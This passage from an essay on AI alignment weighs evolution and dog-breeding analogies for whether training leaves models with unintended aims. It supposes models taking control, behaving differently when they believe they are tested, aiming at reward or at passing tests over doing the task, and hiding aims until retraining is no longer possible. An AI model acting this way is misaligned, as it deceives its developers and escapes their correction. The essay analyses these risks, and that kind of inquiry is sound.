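The essay describes limits to the comparison. A superintelligent dog might replace its owners with creatures that looked after it better. Breeders could not have selected against this, because no dog has ever been able to do it. Critics of the comparison add that developers could not test a machine for such behaviour either. A person would not believe an experimenter who offered to make them emperor of the galaxy, and a capable machine might not believe during a test that it could take control.

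Pope's objection to the evolution analogy also applies to breeding, because breeding works through a genome too. A breeder can change a puppy's innate rewards, but the puppy still has to learn for itself. A human lifetime is a better comparison here, because experience changes the brain directly. But nobody chooses what a human brain finds rewarding, whereas breeders and developers both choose what they reward. The essay therefore treats the two comparisons as complementary, and neither as a substitute for studying trained models. Breeding can also have unplanned results, such as the floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes.

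Dogs are still a useful counterexample to the strong version of the argument. They show that selection can produce roughly the disposition a breeder wanted, at least in the situations where people have kept dogs, even if human evolution shows that selection can also leave creatures indifferent to its criterion.

### How the objections to Skinner apply

One objection is that the argument is circular. If "fitness" means whatever spreads, natural selection favours fitness by definition, and we learn nothing about humans in particular from premise 1. Meehl's answer works here as well. A biologist can find out which foods nourish people without first checking which tastes have spread, and can then explain why a taste for sugar would have helped. Developers specify a machine's reward before training, so saying what they trained it on is not circular. Saying what the machine wants could be circular,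 if someone inferred its aim from a single act and then used that aim to explain the same act. The objection fails as long as people test for aims in other situations.

Human evolution involves reproduction, and ordinary gradient training doesn't. This removes one reason for accepting premise 3, that evolution and training are both selection in the biologist's sense. But the argument doesn't need machines' outputs to have offspring, because a process can fail to determine what a learner responds to whether or not anything in it reproduces. The pecks of Reynolds's pigeons had no offspring, yet one bird came to respond to the triangle and the other to the red.

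A serious objection is that the argument mistakes a shared description for a shared cause. Evolution and training can both raise the average of some score, and Frank's equation describes both, but this doesn't show that they affect aims in similar ways. Supporting premise 3 requires identifying what caused the gap between fitness and human aims, then showing that the same cause operates in training. Two likely causes are that the genome could not specify aims in detail and that early humans had no concept of fitness. Neither applies well to language models. The same objection counts against optimistic arguments from dog breeding, since calling both processes "selection" doesn't show that gradient training will do what breeding did.

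This objection supports the argument because it identifies a cause that evolution and training share. Among early humans, a child always carried its parents' genes. Even if some parents had been able to care about the genes, they would have left no more descendants than equally devoted parents who cared only about the child, so results alone could not favour either aim. Similarly, while reward and task completion go together in training, results alone cannot favour wanting reward over wanting to finish the task, or the reverse.

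Sober and Godfrey-Smith's reply to Fodor does not remove this difficulty, because it concerns what caused success, not what the learner responds to. The difficulty remains even if training is more like learning within a lifetime or dog breeding than like evolution.

It supports only the weak version, however. Two aims can earn equal reward without the unintended one being more likely, and other features of training may favour the intended one. Developers can also deliberately create situations where the two aims lead to different behaviour and reward only the behaviour they want, which natural selection did not do for our ancestors. A developer who suspects that a model is aiming more at passing tests than at writing working code can give it tests that are wrong. This is much harder for an aim that nobody has thought of, or one that would change the model's behaviour only after retraining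 was no longer possible.
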